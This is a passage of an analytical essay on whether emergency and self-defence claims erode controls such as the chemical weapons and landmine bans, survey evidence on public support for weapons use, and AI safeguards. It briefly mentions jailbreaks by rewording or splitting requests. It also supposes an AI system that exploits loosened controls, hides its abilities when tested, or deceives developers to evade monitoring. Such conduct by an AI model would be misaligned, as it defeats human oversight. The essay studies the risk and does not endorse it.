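# Whether emergency and self-defence justifications weaken controls on dangerous technologies

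## What the question is and what its terms mean

Governments and companies restrict some technologies because a few people could do great harm with them. Treaties forbid chemical and biological weapons, export laws limit the sale of goods with military uses, and AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests. When people feel threatened, some ask for these rules to be relaxed so that they can use the restricted technology to protect themselves. Whether such episodes weaken the rules is an old question in law and politics, and much of the evidence comes from outside AI. The question now applies to AI too, because the most capable models are useful to both attackers and defenders, and because an advanced AI system might anticipate the pressure to relax the rules and exploit it for its own ends.

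### A town asks for a banned weapon

Suppose a foreign army is shelling a town. The town's country has signed a treaty that forbids chlorine shells, but forty old ones are in a sealed depot nearby, awaiting disposal. The town council asks the government to let the garrison's gunners use them just this once.

A *control* is a rule or technical measure that limits who may build, hold or use a dangerous technology, and for what. The treaty and the padlock on the depot are both controls. The council wants an *exception*, which is permission to do something a control forbids, limited to stated users, uses or times. Suppose the government agrees and the siege lifts in March. In October the gunners still have the shells they did not fire, and the border police have persuaded the authorities to give them a few for clearing smugglers out of tunnels. This is *erosion*, a loosening of controls that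 outlasts the danger given as its reason, or spreads beyond the users and uses for which the authorities granted it. Either is enough to count as erosion, and in the town both have happened.

The council's letter probably mixes several arguments together. One is that people will die within days unless something changes. This is an *emergency justification*, the claim that an urgent danger makes it right to set a control aside, whoever or whatever caused the danger. The council could have made the same argument for using restricted chlorine to disinfect the water if a flood had contaminated the wells. A *self-defence justification*, unlike an emergency justification, requires an enemy. It is the claim that an attack, under way or expected, makes it right to set the control aside. The attacker can be software, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The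 council may also point out that the army across the river belongs to a country that never signed the treaty. This is a *rivalry justification*, the claim that a control must give way because a competitor is not bound by it, and it would be just as strong or weak in peacetime.

These claims differ in how long they can sustain an exception. Floods and sieges end, and anyone can see when they have. But a competitor may stay outside a treaty for generations. An expected attack poses some of the same difficulty, because there is no particular day when the expectation clearly ends.

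### Necessity, proportionality and Article 51

An act of defence meets the test of *necessity* if nothing less harmful would have worked. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), the philosopher Seth Lazar says that a defender who can save his life either by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg must break the leg. On Lazar's account, necessity depends on the evidence that a reasonable person in the defender's place would have, so a defender who shoots does not fail the test merely because he could have raised a barrier by pressing a button he did not know about. The options also seldom work equally well. If disarming the attacker succeeds half the time and shooting her succeeds nine times in ten, always choosing the gentler option would ignore the victim's interests. The council can appeal to both points, because it does not know whether a relief column will arrive and it thinks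 gas is more likely to work than waiting.

International lawyers use "necessity" in a stricter sense, for a plea by which a state excuses its breach of an obligation. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes it as a defence for a state that can save an essential interest only by breaking an obligation to a less imperilled state. The standard wording is Article 25 of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. The breach must be the "only way" to meet "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. A state that contributed to the situation cannot use the plea, and some obligations exclude it. Article 27 adds that the duty to comply returns once the excuse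 no longer applies. In law, then, an emergency suspends a rule without otherwise changing it, and "erosion" means that the rule does not return afterwards.

*Proportionality* requires that the harm a defender does fit the threat he averts. Lazar distinguishes it from necessity with an example. Someone who saves ten people from an unjustified attack but harms one bystander may well have acted proportionately, yet he fails the test of necessity if he could have saved the ten with less harm. In the town's case, the wind matters because any harm from chlorine that drifts over a village on the far bank also counts. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) treats both tests as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The judges also thought that proportionality might not by itself rule out nuclear weapons in every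 case of self-defence. Proportionality is therefore a rather weak protection for a control when the threat is large enough.

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter is the main written rule on self-defence between states, so the town's government would rely on it, not the council. It preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and the state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. An exception modelled on Article 51 therefore has a starting condition, an end and a body to which the user must answer. The wording covers an attack that occurs, so it is narrower than the self-defence justification defined above, which includes expected attacks. The scope of the right has long been disputed. A United Nations record of a debate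 on the definition of aggression includes the view that states should not use the article as a pretext for widening the lawful use of force.

Even if the government meets all of these conditions, self-defence does not make its use of gas lawful. The International Court of Justice held that a weapon already unlawful in itself, by treaty or custom, stays unlawful when a state uses it for a legitimate purpose. But the court took the view that environmental treaties could not have been meant to deprive a state of its right of self-defence. Whether self-defence can override a control therefore depends largely on whether its drafters meant it to apply in war. A government determined to have the weapon may also be able to leave the treaty lawfully, as several European states have done with the ban on anti-personnel landmines.

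### The same terms applied to AI

A *dual-use technology* serves both protective or civilian purposes and harmful ones. Chlorine, for example, is used to disinfect drinking water and to fill shells. The European Union's definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, covers items with both civil and military purposes and expressly includes software. An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn a question into an answer or an instruction into working code. It can be dual-use in a more awkward way, because the same answer may serve both sides. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weak points of national plans against biological attack. Both a health official and an attacker would need that information.

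Developers deal with such requests through *safeguards*: the training, filters and monitoring that make an AI model refuse or report dangerous requests. They train the model to refuse, often by attacking it and then training it to withstand those attacks. Separate filters check requests and responses, and monitors look for users whose requests suggest bad intent, so that the developer can cut them off. Bengio and colleagues find each of these safeguards useful but unreliable. Users sometimes get round them by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and one public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Monitoring can also hinder legitimate safety research, which leads to demand for exceptions. One response is a *trusted access* scheme, which gives vetted users a model that refuses fewer requests than the public version.

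Safeguards of this kind depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* gives up that control by publishing the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers that are set during training and determine its output), so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Bengio and colleagues stress that users can remove the safeguards from such a model much more easily, and that nobody can recall it. Even if a hosting site takes its copy down, people who have already downloaded the model still have theirs.

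A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The term appears in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as the first US state statute specifically on frontier AI safety. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes these developers as companies that use an extraordinary amount of computing power. A *misaligned AI system* is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

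### How to tell whether a control has weakened

A loosening counts as justified adaptation rather than erosion when it rests on a reason that would hold without the danger, and when the people responsible for the control have examined that reason openly. Suppose the siege shows that the country's limit on storing chlorine was too low for waterworks to get through a month without deliveries. After the war, the legislature holds hearings and permanently raises the limit. The new limit outlasts the siege, but the siege is no longer the reason for it. The case of the border police and their tunnels meets neither condition.

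If a danger never ends, an exception granted because of it can never outlast it. The exception may therefore never count as erosion, even though the control is plainly weaker than it was. This problem often arises when rivalry is the justification. It is therefore better to measure how much the control has weakened before arguing about whether the weakening is justified. The measurement should cover who may use the technology, for what, for how long, and whether the change can be undone.

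| Measure | What the council asked for | The town in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The garrison's gunners | The gunners and the border police |
| For what | Firing on the siege lines | Clearing tunnels as well |
| For how long | Until the siege ends | Seven months after its end, with no date set |
| Can it be undone? | Yes: unused shells go back to the depot | Partly: three shells are missing, and two dozen gunners know how to use them |

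The last row is the most important for a government to get right, and the easiest to overlook, because everything still seems reversible on the day of the request. The difference between reversible and irreversible decisions is starker in AI. A developer that regrets a trusted access scheme can close the accounts, but once it publishes a model's weights, it has in effect let everyone use the model for any purpose and cannot undo that.

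The starting point of the comparison matters too. Bengio and colleagues discuss judging an open-weight release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Each release can look acceptable on that basis while the total risk rises. Exceptions can add up in the same way. If the police ask for three shells when the gunners already have forty, the request looks trivial. It looks like a change of policy only when someone compares it with the sealed depot.

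### The argument in five premises

The suspicion about AI can now be stated as an argument with five premises, which concludes that an AI system could benefit from the pressure that danger puts on controls, and would try to. All five premises have to be true, so the argument is more fragile than it sounds when told as a story. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about one in three. Premises 1 to 3 are about people and institutions, and they could be true and would matter even in a world without AI.

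1. Danger raises demand for defensive use of a restricted technology. Surveys in which threatened people want the limits kept or tightened would count against this. The town might, after all, react to a gas attack by wanting every shell in the country destroyed.

2. Demand produces exceptions. The evidence to look for here is refusal, above all where the danger was real and the request popular. Cases in which a government met the need by permitted means, such as a relief column, also count against the premise.

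3. Exceptions outlast or outgrow the danger. Exceptions that ended on time, with the equipment handed back and no new users, would tell against it. These are hard to collect, because an exception that expires quietly makes no news, and a list of famous cases will overstate how often erosion happens.

4. An AI system could foresee this. In a weak sense that is nearly trivial: if the pattern exists, people have written about it, and models learn from what people write. The premise needs something stronger, namely that a system could tell which danger will loosen which control, and when, well enough to plan around it. Poor forecasts of that sort would be evidence against it, though weaker evidence than one would like. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a system that does so could hide its ability.

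5. It could gain from this, and would act on it. These are separate claims, and either may fail. There may be nothing to gain if exceptions bring closer supervision with them, as a trusted access scheme might if the developer logs everything its vetted users do. As for acting, the telling evidence would be a thorough search of real deployments for systems that work against their controls, and a search that found none. California's law will supply a little of this. DLA Piper (2025) lists among the incidents covered by its reporting rules a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. Even a confirmed case would fall well short of showing that a system had exploited a public emergency, and a year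 with no reports would count against the premise only to the extent that developers can catch a model deceiving them.

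## Whether the public asks for dangerous technologies when it feels threatened

Most of the evidence on premise 1, that danger raises demand for defensive use of a restricted technology, comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give random groups of people different versions of the same story and compare their answers. If one group reads that 100 soldiers will die, another reads that 40,000 will, and nothing else differs, then any gap in the answers too large to be chance is due to the number of deaths. This method is good at identifying what changes people's views but less good at measuring demand, because choosing an answer in a survey is not the same as asking for something.

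### An invented war with Iran

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, used such an experiment to test whether Americans regard the use of nuclear weapons as unthinkable, as talk of a "nuclear taboo" implies. They found only a weak aversion, and willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically when these were more effective than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. People who still objected seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. That fear is a fragile basis for a control, because someone who objects only for this reason may stop objecting if an official persuades him that the case is unique.

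*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) surveyed people about a hypothetical war with Iran. As War on the Rocks describes the scenario, Iran started the war, which has already killed more than 10,000 American service members, and an invasion would probably kill 20,000 more. The president could instead bomb a major Iranian city. In the experiment's three versions, the bombing was a nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that kills 2 million, or a conventional strike that kills 100,000. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, respondents first said whether they preferred the ground war or the strike, and then how they would feel about the strike if the government went ahead with it.

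The best-known result, as Sagan told Stanford News (2017), is that 60% of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* puts approval at just over 59% for either nuclear strike, and explains that respondents could back the president's order even if they would have chosen differently themselves. The figure therefore measures consent and is not evidence that the public would demand the strike. Consent still matters, because a government that wants to set a rule aside may need only that from the public.

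Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, ran the scenario again in autumn 2024 with 2,957 American adults from a paid online panel, and varied the number of soldiers at risk. In their mock news story, Iranian jets sink an American aircraft carrier and the United States then invades. The United States will win either way, but a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad would end the war sooner and, in the conditions shown below, spare all the remaining soldiers. Respondents said which option they would "prefer". The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper's supplement.

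| US deaths expected if the ground war goes on | Prefer a strike that kills 100,000 civilians | Prefer a strike that kills 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Each cell holds about 200 people, so a gap of four or five points between neighbouring rows may be chance. The top row also comes from a separate wave five weeks after the others. The safest comparison is therefore between 100 deaths and 40,000. Support for the smaller strike rises from about a fifth to a half between those two rows, far more than chance could explain. About half of that rise comes from people who said they only slightly preferred the strike. The share who strongly preferred it rose from 8% to 15%.

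Slovic and colleagues also asked about eight attitudes that they treat as signs of punitiveness, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Across the conditions, about 47% of the most punitive respondents preferred the smaller strike, against about 10% of the least punitive. That gap is wider than the one between the versions with 100 and 40,000 American deaths, so some of the apparent demand for protection may be a wish to punish. But women were more willing than men to bomb in every version that gave the number of soldiers at risk, and less willing in the version that did not mention the soldiers' deaths. Slovic and colleagues infer that women cared more about protecting the troops, which would be hard to explain if punishment were the only motive.

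Two further results suggest how an official might win support for an exception. A strike that cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 was less popular than one that cut them from 8,000 to none, although both save 8,000 soldiers. Respondents seem to value ending the danger entirely, beyond the number of lives saved. When people who had first considered only the 2-million-death strike could also choose the 100,000-death one, overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose. Adding the larger strike for those who had started with the smaller one barely changed support (31.6% before, 32.2% after). An exception may therefore gain support when officials present it as the moderate version of something worse, though here support rose only when people had considered the larger strike first.

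This evidence fits premise 1 only loosely. The respondents were not in danger themselves, and the soldiers were in danger because their own government had chosen to invade. A strike would also be hard to justify under the test of necessity, because the United States would win without it. The experiments show that a moral inhibition weakens when people weigh it against the lives of their own side, which makes the premise more believable but does not establish it.

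### Autonomous weapons and the effect of wording

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are closer to the subject of AI, and people surveyed about them tend to start out opposed. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter recalls that a majority of the Americans she surveyed in 2013 opposed such weapons. People who were unsure leaned towards caution. Her earlier paper, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), reports that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public did. Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops, whose lives the weapons are supposed to save.

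Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was. He compared people who answered a plain question with people who first read a reason for having the weapons, such as that they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report of a talk in a student newspaper, the Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him as saying that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, which is a justification based on rivalry rather than self-defence.

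Carpenter objected that the experiment used only hypothetical cases that favoured the weapons, and that researchers who supply reasons are no longer measuring what the public thinks. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). He admitted that he had no version in which the weapons were definitely worse than others, and said he expected such a version to increase opposition. But he wanted to test whether people would still oppose the weapons when they were described favourably, and he found that opposition weakened. He used a convenience sample rather than a cross-section of the population, but participants who read no reasons were opposed on balance, as Carpenter's had been.

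Both sides of the dispute accept that people's answers depend on how the question is presented, which creates a difficulty for premise 1. According to the Colgate report, Horowitz also found more support when the question was about costs and benefits than when it was about morals, even among people who had read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. If so, some of the difference in support came from the kind of question asked, not from any danger or promise of protection.

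### Whether hypothetical answers predict real demands

Horowitz gives one reason to doubt that the public asks for dangerous technologies when it feels threatened. Citizens know little about most foreign policy and weapons questions, so a survey may record what the political scientist John Zaller calls "non-attitudes", opinions people form because someone has asked for them. We can learn from such opinions how people might react to a speech by the president, but not what they would write to him about unprompted.

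Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise the nuclear experiments for a different reason. They argue that fictitious scenarios lack real political stakes and context, and so are weak evidence of how strong the norms against nuclear weapons are. Their own experiment, run shortly before the 2016 presidential election, used statements about nuclear weapons that Donald Trump had made to the media. It therefore involved real politicians and party loyalties, but still no real attack. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, calls the evidence from this literature impressive but contested, and argues that problems in the underlying theory limit what we can learn from it about the past and future of nuclear weapons.

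An article in Iran Daily, an Iranian newspaper, describes a repeat of the Iran scenario in which most civilian and most military respondents opposed the strike. Many of them thought the question itself immoral. This may not contradict the 60% approval figure, because Slovic and colleagues also found that no more than half of respondents preferred the strike in any condition. Most people can decline to choose the strike while many of them would still accept it from a president. The repeat does show that quoting the approval figure alone is misleading.

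A better test would be to survey people who feel a real threat and ask about a weapon that a rule actually denies them. Iran comes closest. CISSM (2022), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, reported that a "large and stable majority" of Iranians still rejected the idea of having nuclear weapons, even though fewer of them than before knew that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbids Iran from having them or that a religious ruling declares them un-Islamic. Less than two years later, *A majority of Iranians now favor possessing nuclear weapons* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) reported the opposite, based on a survey of 2,280 Iranians between February and May 2024. The survey, run with the polling company IranPoll, used an online panel built to match the population by region, age, income and gender.

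If opinion moved that far, this is the best support for premise 1 in any of these surveys, because it concerns people who might come under attack themselves and a weapon that a treaty denies them. But the two surveys were separate, and some of the difference may come from their samples or wording. They also don't show that fear caused the change. In 2022 fewer than half of Iranians expected the 2015 nuclear deal to return, and people may lose interest in keeping a deal because the other side has left it, even if they feel no less safe. Support for owning a weapon also doesn't imply support for using it.

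### Support for military AI and for AI safety rules

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most recent large survey on AI and war, which did not use an invented conflict. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The mildest use was analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

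Support was higher for uses that do not kill, and it fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, including Finland, which borders Russia, and Taiwan, which faces China. Both governments have obvious reasons to want any weapon that works, but their publics still set the same limit as Carpenter's respondents did in 2013. After four years of war in Ukraine, that limit has held, at least in public opinion.

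Short of that line, the results favour premise 1. In Europe, distrust of Russia was associated with more support for military AI. Across the countries as a whole, so was the belief that AI is risky. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that some people who see AI as dangerous conclude that their own armed forces need it. Another possible explanation is that some respondents give high scores to whatever a survey asks about. The finding about Russia came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, and neither result can show which attitude causes which. Hawkish views and a belief in AI's benefits were also associated with support, and the belief in benefits was the strongest predictor.

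American opinion on AI safety rules seems to count against the idea that the public asks for dangerous technologies when it feels threatened. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from AI, says in a commentary on the 2026 congressional elections that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. It also says that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The commentary gives no pollster, date or question wording, and the organisation has a stake in the answer, so these figures are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

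Even if these figures are accurate, they concern a choice between rules and faster progress, and most people can live with slower progress. A fair test of premise 1 would instead have people weigh the rules against a danger, by asking, say, whether a hospital under attack by hackers should get an AI model with fewer refusals. Given what Horowitz found, it would be rash to assume that four in five would still choose the rules. People might also want both: strict rules for companies and an exception for the hospital.

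Whether the public asks for a dangerous technology probably depends more on what people think is the source of the danger than on how much danger they feel. In the Iran scenario the enemy is the threat and the weapon is the remedy, but with AI the technology itself can be the threat. 80,000 Hours believes that the break-ins at Hugging Face and the resignation of the AI researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI, and it expects a worse incident to make the public want to interfere with AI companies for its own sake. If this one organisation's reading is right, danger can also raise demand for tighter controls. The positive link between perceived risk and support for military AI suggests that the same person can have both reactions, wanting the technology kept from everyone except their own side.

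### Who does the asking

In the Iran scenario, unlike in the shelled town, nobody outside the government asks for anything. In the mock article, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives the president a report that includes the nuclear option, and respondents say which course they prefer. Horowitz's respondents likewise read someone else's case for the weapons. So the experiments test whether the public accepts or refuses what officials propose, and the public does become more permissive as the expected losses grow. They provide almost no evidence on whether people would ask for such weapons unprompted. Similarly, a government's decision to leave the landmine treaty does not show that its voters wanted the mines.

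Horowitz thinks officials, campaigners and other elites largely shape public opinion on such questions, because they know more than the public and choose how a weapon is described to it. If he is right, official pressure may cause a rise in public support rather than result from it. On AI, 80,000 Hours describes a president who opposes binding regulation and an electorate that mostly favours rules. The clearest requests for looser limits in 2026 also come from institutions and professionals. The Pentagon has sought them in its dispute with the AI company Anthropic over restrictions on military use, and security specialists complain that AI models refuse to help them.

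Soldiers may not want what their ministries want, and an armed service can press for an exception that many of its own members dislike. Carpenter found the strongest opposition to autonomous weapons among active-duty troops. The article in Iran Daily reports that nearly half of Americans with military training want much tighter limits on the use of their country's nuclear weapons, and that 21% of them would never use the weapons at all.

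There is good evidence for the weaker version of premise 1, that people will accept a weapon when an official tells them it would save lives on their own side. The evidence for the stronger version, that frightened people demand restricted technologies, comes mainly from two surveys of Iranians that are hard to compare. The weaker version may be enough for the rest of the argument, provided that somebody with authority wants an exception to the controls.

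## Self-defence and the bans on weapons

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Within a year all four had left, and so had Finland. These withdrawals support premise 2, that demand produces exceptions, less than they appear to, because the treaty has no exception for self-defence and its other members did not offer one. The five governments freed themselves from the ban by leaving, but Ukraine, which was under attack, could not lawfully withdraw. A threatened government's options therefore depend partly on how the drafters of a ban dealt with self-defence.

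### Four ways a ban can treat self-defence

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 makes no exception for self-defence. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, hold or use chemical weapons, so the ban applies even to a state that is losing a war. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty lets members keep small quantities for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, but not for use against an enemy. A member can withdraw on ninety days' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in jeopardy, but no state has done so.

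United States policy on tear gas and other riot-control agents includes a defensive exception. In *Executive Order 11850*, President Ford (1975) renounced the first use of these agents in war "except in defensive military modes to save lives". He gave four examples: controlling rioting prisoners of war, repelling attackers who hide behind civilians, rescuing downed aircrews, and protecting convoys behind the lines. Every use needs the president's approval in advance. The order tightened earlier practice, since American troops in Vietnam had used tear gas freely, even to drive fighters out of bunkers.

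The weak point in Ford's order is the phrase "such as" before the four cases, which makes them examples instead of a complete list. Even before the order, Moorer (1973), in *Memorandum JCSM–487–73*, wrote as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the existing policy needed "clarification and amplification" to cover evacuating civilians and guarding nuclear weapons against terrorists. In 2007 a Pentagon official told a Senate committee that the Bush administration thought it could read Ford's order more loosely. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter than the order, forbidding riot control agents "as a method of warfare" whether or not they would save lives. But when the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required the president to leave Ford's order unaltered.

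The landmine treaty, usually called the Ottawa Convention, combines an absolute ban with a right to withdraw. UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* gives the full text, in which members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, hold or transfer anti-personnel mines. Article 3 lets them keep the minimum number they need for training in detection and clearance, and Article 19 rules out reservations, the opt-outs states often attach when joining a treaty. Under Article 20, a member may leave by sending a full explanation of its reasons to the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and waiting six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal "shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict".

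In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that using them would "generally" break the law of armed conflict. But it said it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing these conclusions, and it passed on the president's casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against it had also rejected the court's finding that international law contains no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, so the split was not simply between supporters and opponents of the weapons.

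One of those three, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, accepted the general finding but objected to leaving the question open. In his *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, he reasoned that if nuclear weapons are lawful at all, necessity and proportionality would already confine their use to cases in which a state's survival is at stake. By that reasoning, the court had declined to rule on the only case that mattered. Judge Fleischhauer, who voted for the paragraph, described the permissible case more fully. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, he would allow nuclear use as a last resort, including in collective self-defence, for a state that was under nuclear, biological or chemical attack or whose existence was otherwise threatened. Leaving the question open lets governments with nuclear weapons keep planning to use them without asking anyone for an exception.

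The wording of a ban does not determine whether countries will stay in it. A country at war can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention more easily than the Ottawa Convention, but only the Ottawa Convention has lost members.

### Five countries leave the Ottawa Convention

In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025), the four ministers argued that threats to the NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly since their countries ratified the treaty. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" over new weapons, and promised to follow humanitarian law. This is a self-defence justification based on an expected attack. The statement gives no estimate of how many mines the four armies needed or on which stretches of border.

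Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said on the same day that the region should act together, but that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines (Euronews, 2025). The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence described the joint recommendation as a "strategic message" that the four countries would use every possibility to strengthen deterrence. For Estonia, at least, leaving the treaty seems to have been mainly a signal to Russia and a gesture of solidarity with its neighbours.

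Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his country would leave too. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), the three Baltic states deposited their withdrawals on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 10 January 2026 for Finland, and 20 February 2026 for Poland, according to Brussels Signal's *Lithuania officially withdraws from UN Convention banning anti-personnel mines*. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Each went through parliament, in a process that Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls "formal, but rushed".

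Other members protested, but they had no power to stop a lawful exit. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that at their annual meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, also speaking for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak.

Article 20 may have hastened the departures. Its drafters wanted to stop governments from abandoning the ban during a war, when they would be most tempted to. But a government that expects an attack and thinks it might want mines then has to leave at least six months before the fighting starts. *Legality and Reality*, a brief from the Tallinn defence think tank ICDS, likewise argues that the five states, having seen what happened to Ukraine, left while they could still do so lawfully.

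### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine ratified the convention in 2005. Russia, which never joined, has used mines extensively against Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine soon began to use them too. In November 2024 Ukraine told the other members that it still intended to destroy its Soviet-era stockpile of some 4.3 million mines, and in the same month it received a first delivery of new mines from the United States (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). President Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 proposing withdrawal. Because the war would have kept a withdrawal from taking effect, the government announced in July that it would "suspend the operation" of the convention instead.

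The convention has no clause on suspension, so Ukraine relied on general treaty law. Its foreign ministry argued that the present circumstances did not exist when Ukraine joined and that nobody could have foreseen them. ICDS reads this as an appeal to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend a treaty when a fundamental change of circumstances has radically transformed its obligations. ICDS finds the argument hard to sustain, because the purpose of the landmine ban is to restrain armies in wartime.

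The other members rejected the suspension in December 2025. According to Abramson, they declared in their final report that no member may suspend the treaty or its duties under it, and invited Ukraine to keep working with them. Several states also sent formal objections to the United Nations. ICDS thinks members might be able to take Ukraine to court, though they would first have to show that any member may enforce the treaty, even one the breach did not harm.

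The treaty's members refused to make an exception for Ukraine, the country with the strongest claim to one, and Ukraine went ahead anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, reports that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including some delivered by drones. The ban remains intact in law, and other governments can still call Ukraine's conduct a breach, but the ban has had much less effect on what happens at the front.

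### Whether the mines are worth having

The military case for mines draws on the war in Ukraine. A minefield slows attackers and pushes them towards ground that the defender's guns cover. An army that knows there are mines ahead must advance cautiously even if it can clear them. ICDS's main example is the Surovikin Line, more than 800 km of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields that Russia built across southern Ukraine, which helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 km deep and plan to lay anti-personnel mines in it only if fighting breaks out.

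Poland also intends to keep its mines in storage. Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026) quotes the deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, as saying that Poland would lay them only under a "realistic threat of Russian aggression", because it did not want to close off land to its citizens. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the army would soon be able to mine the eastern border within 48 hours. If this works as planned, the mines will pose little danger to Polish civilians in peacetime, but the prospect of a mined border will still worry Russian planners.

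In *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, Garbino and Anctil Avoine doubt that anti-personnel mines are worth much. They point out that armies use them mostly to stop enemy engineers from clearing anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not forbid. Against infantry, a defender may lawfully use a claymore, a mine that a soldier sets off by wire. Minefields work only when troops watch them and can fire on anyone who tries to cross, and even very large ones failed to stop the attackers in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and 2023. Garbino and Anctil Avoine also warn that mines can injure or kill the defenders, and that enemies can dig them up and lay them again.

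The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. ICDS acknowledges that its tactical discussion covers landmines in general, so the Surovikin Line cannot show how much banned anti-personnel mines contributed. But Garbino and Anctil Avoine concede that the banned mines have a military use, which is to protect anti-vehicle mines from engineers. The Ukrainian attack in 2023 would presumably have gone better if engineers had been able to lift mines quickly. A claymore can provide some of this protection, but a soldier has to set it off, and small armies with long borders are short of soldiers. If a minefield needs watching anyway, though, the soldier has to be there in either case.

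Neither side compares the same defensive line with and without anti-personnel mines. Until someone does, the five governments have shown that the mines could be useful, but not that they are necessary in Lazar's sense, which requires that nothing less harmful would work about as well.

Humanitarian groups have stronger evidence about harm. According to Human Rights Watch, mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84% were civilians. These figures do not measure the effect of the withdrawals. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members of the treaty, and the number in Syria rose by more than 50% because people were going home. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes a *Landmine Monitor* co-author calling Syria "a post-war crisis". The Polish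 plan to store mines until an attack protects civilians before a war, but people who return to mined land afterwards would likewise be at risk.

### Production, exports and the change in American policy

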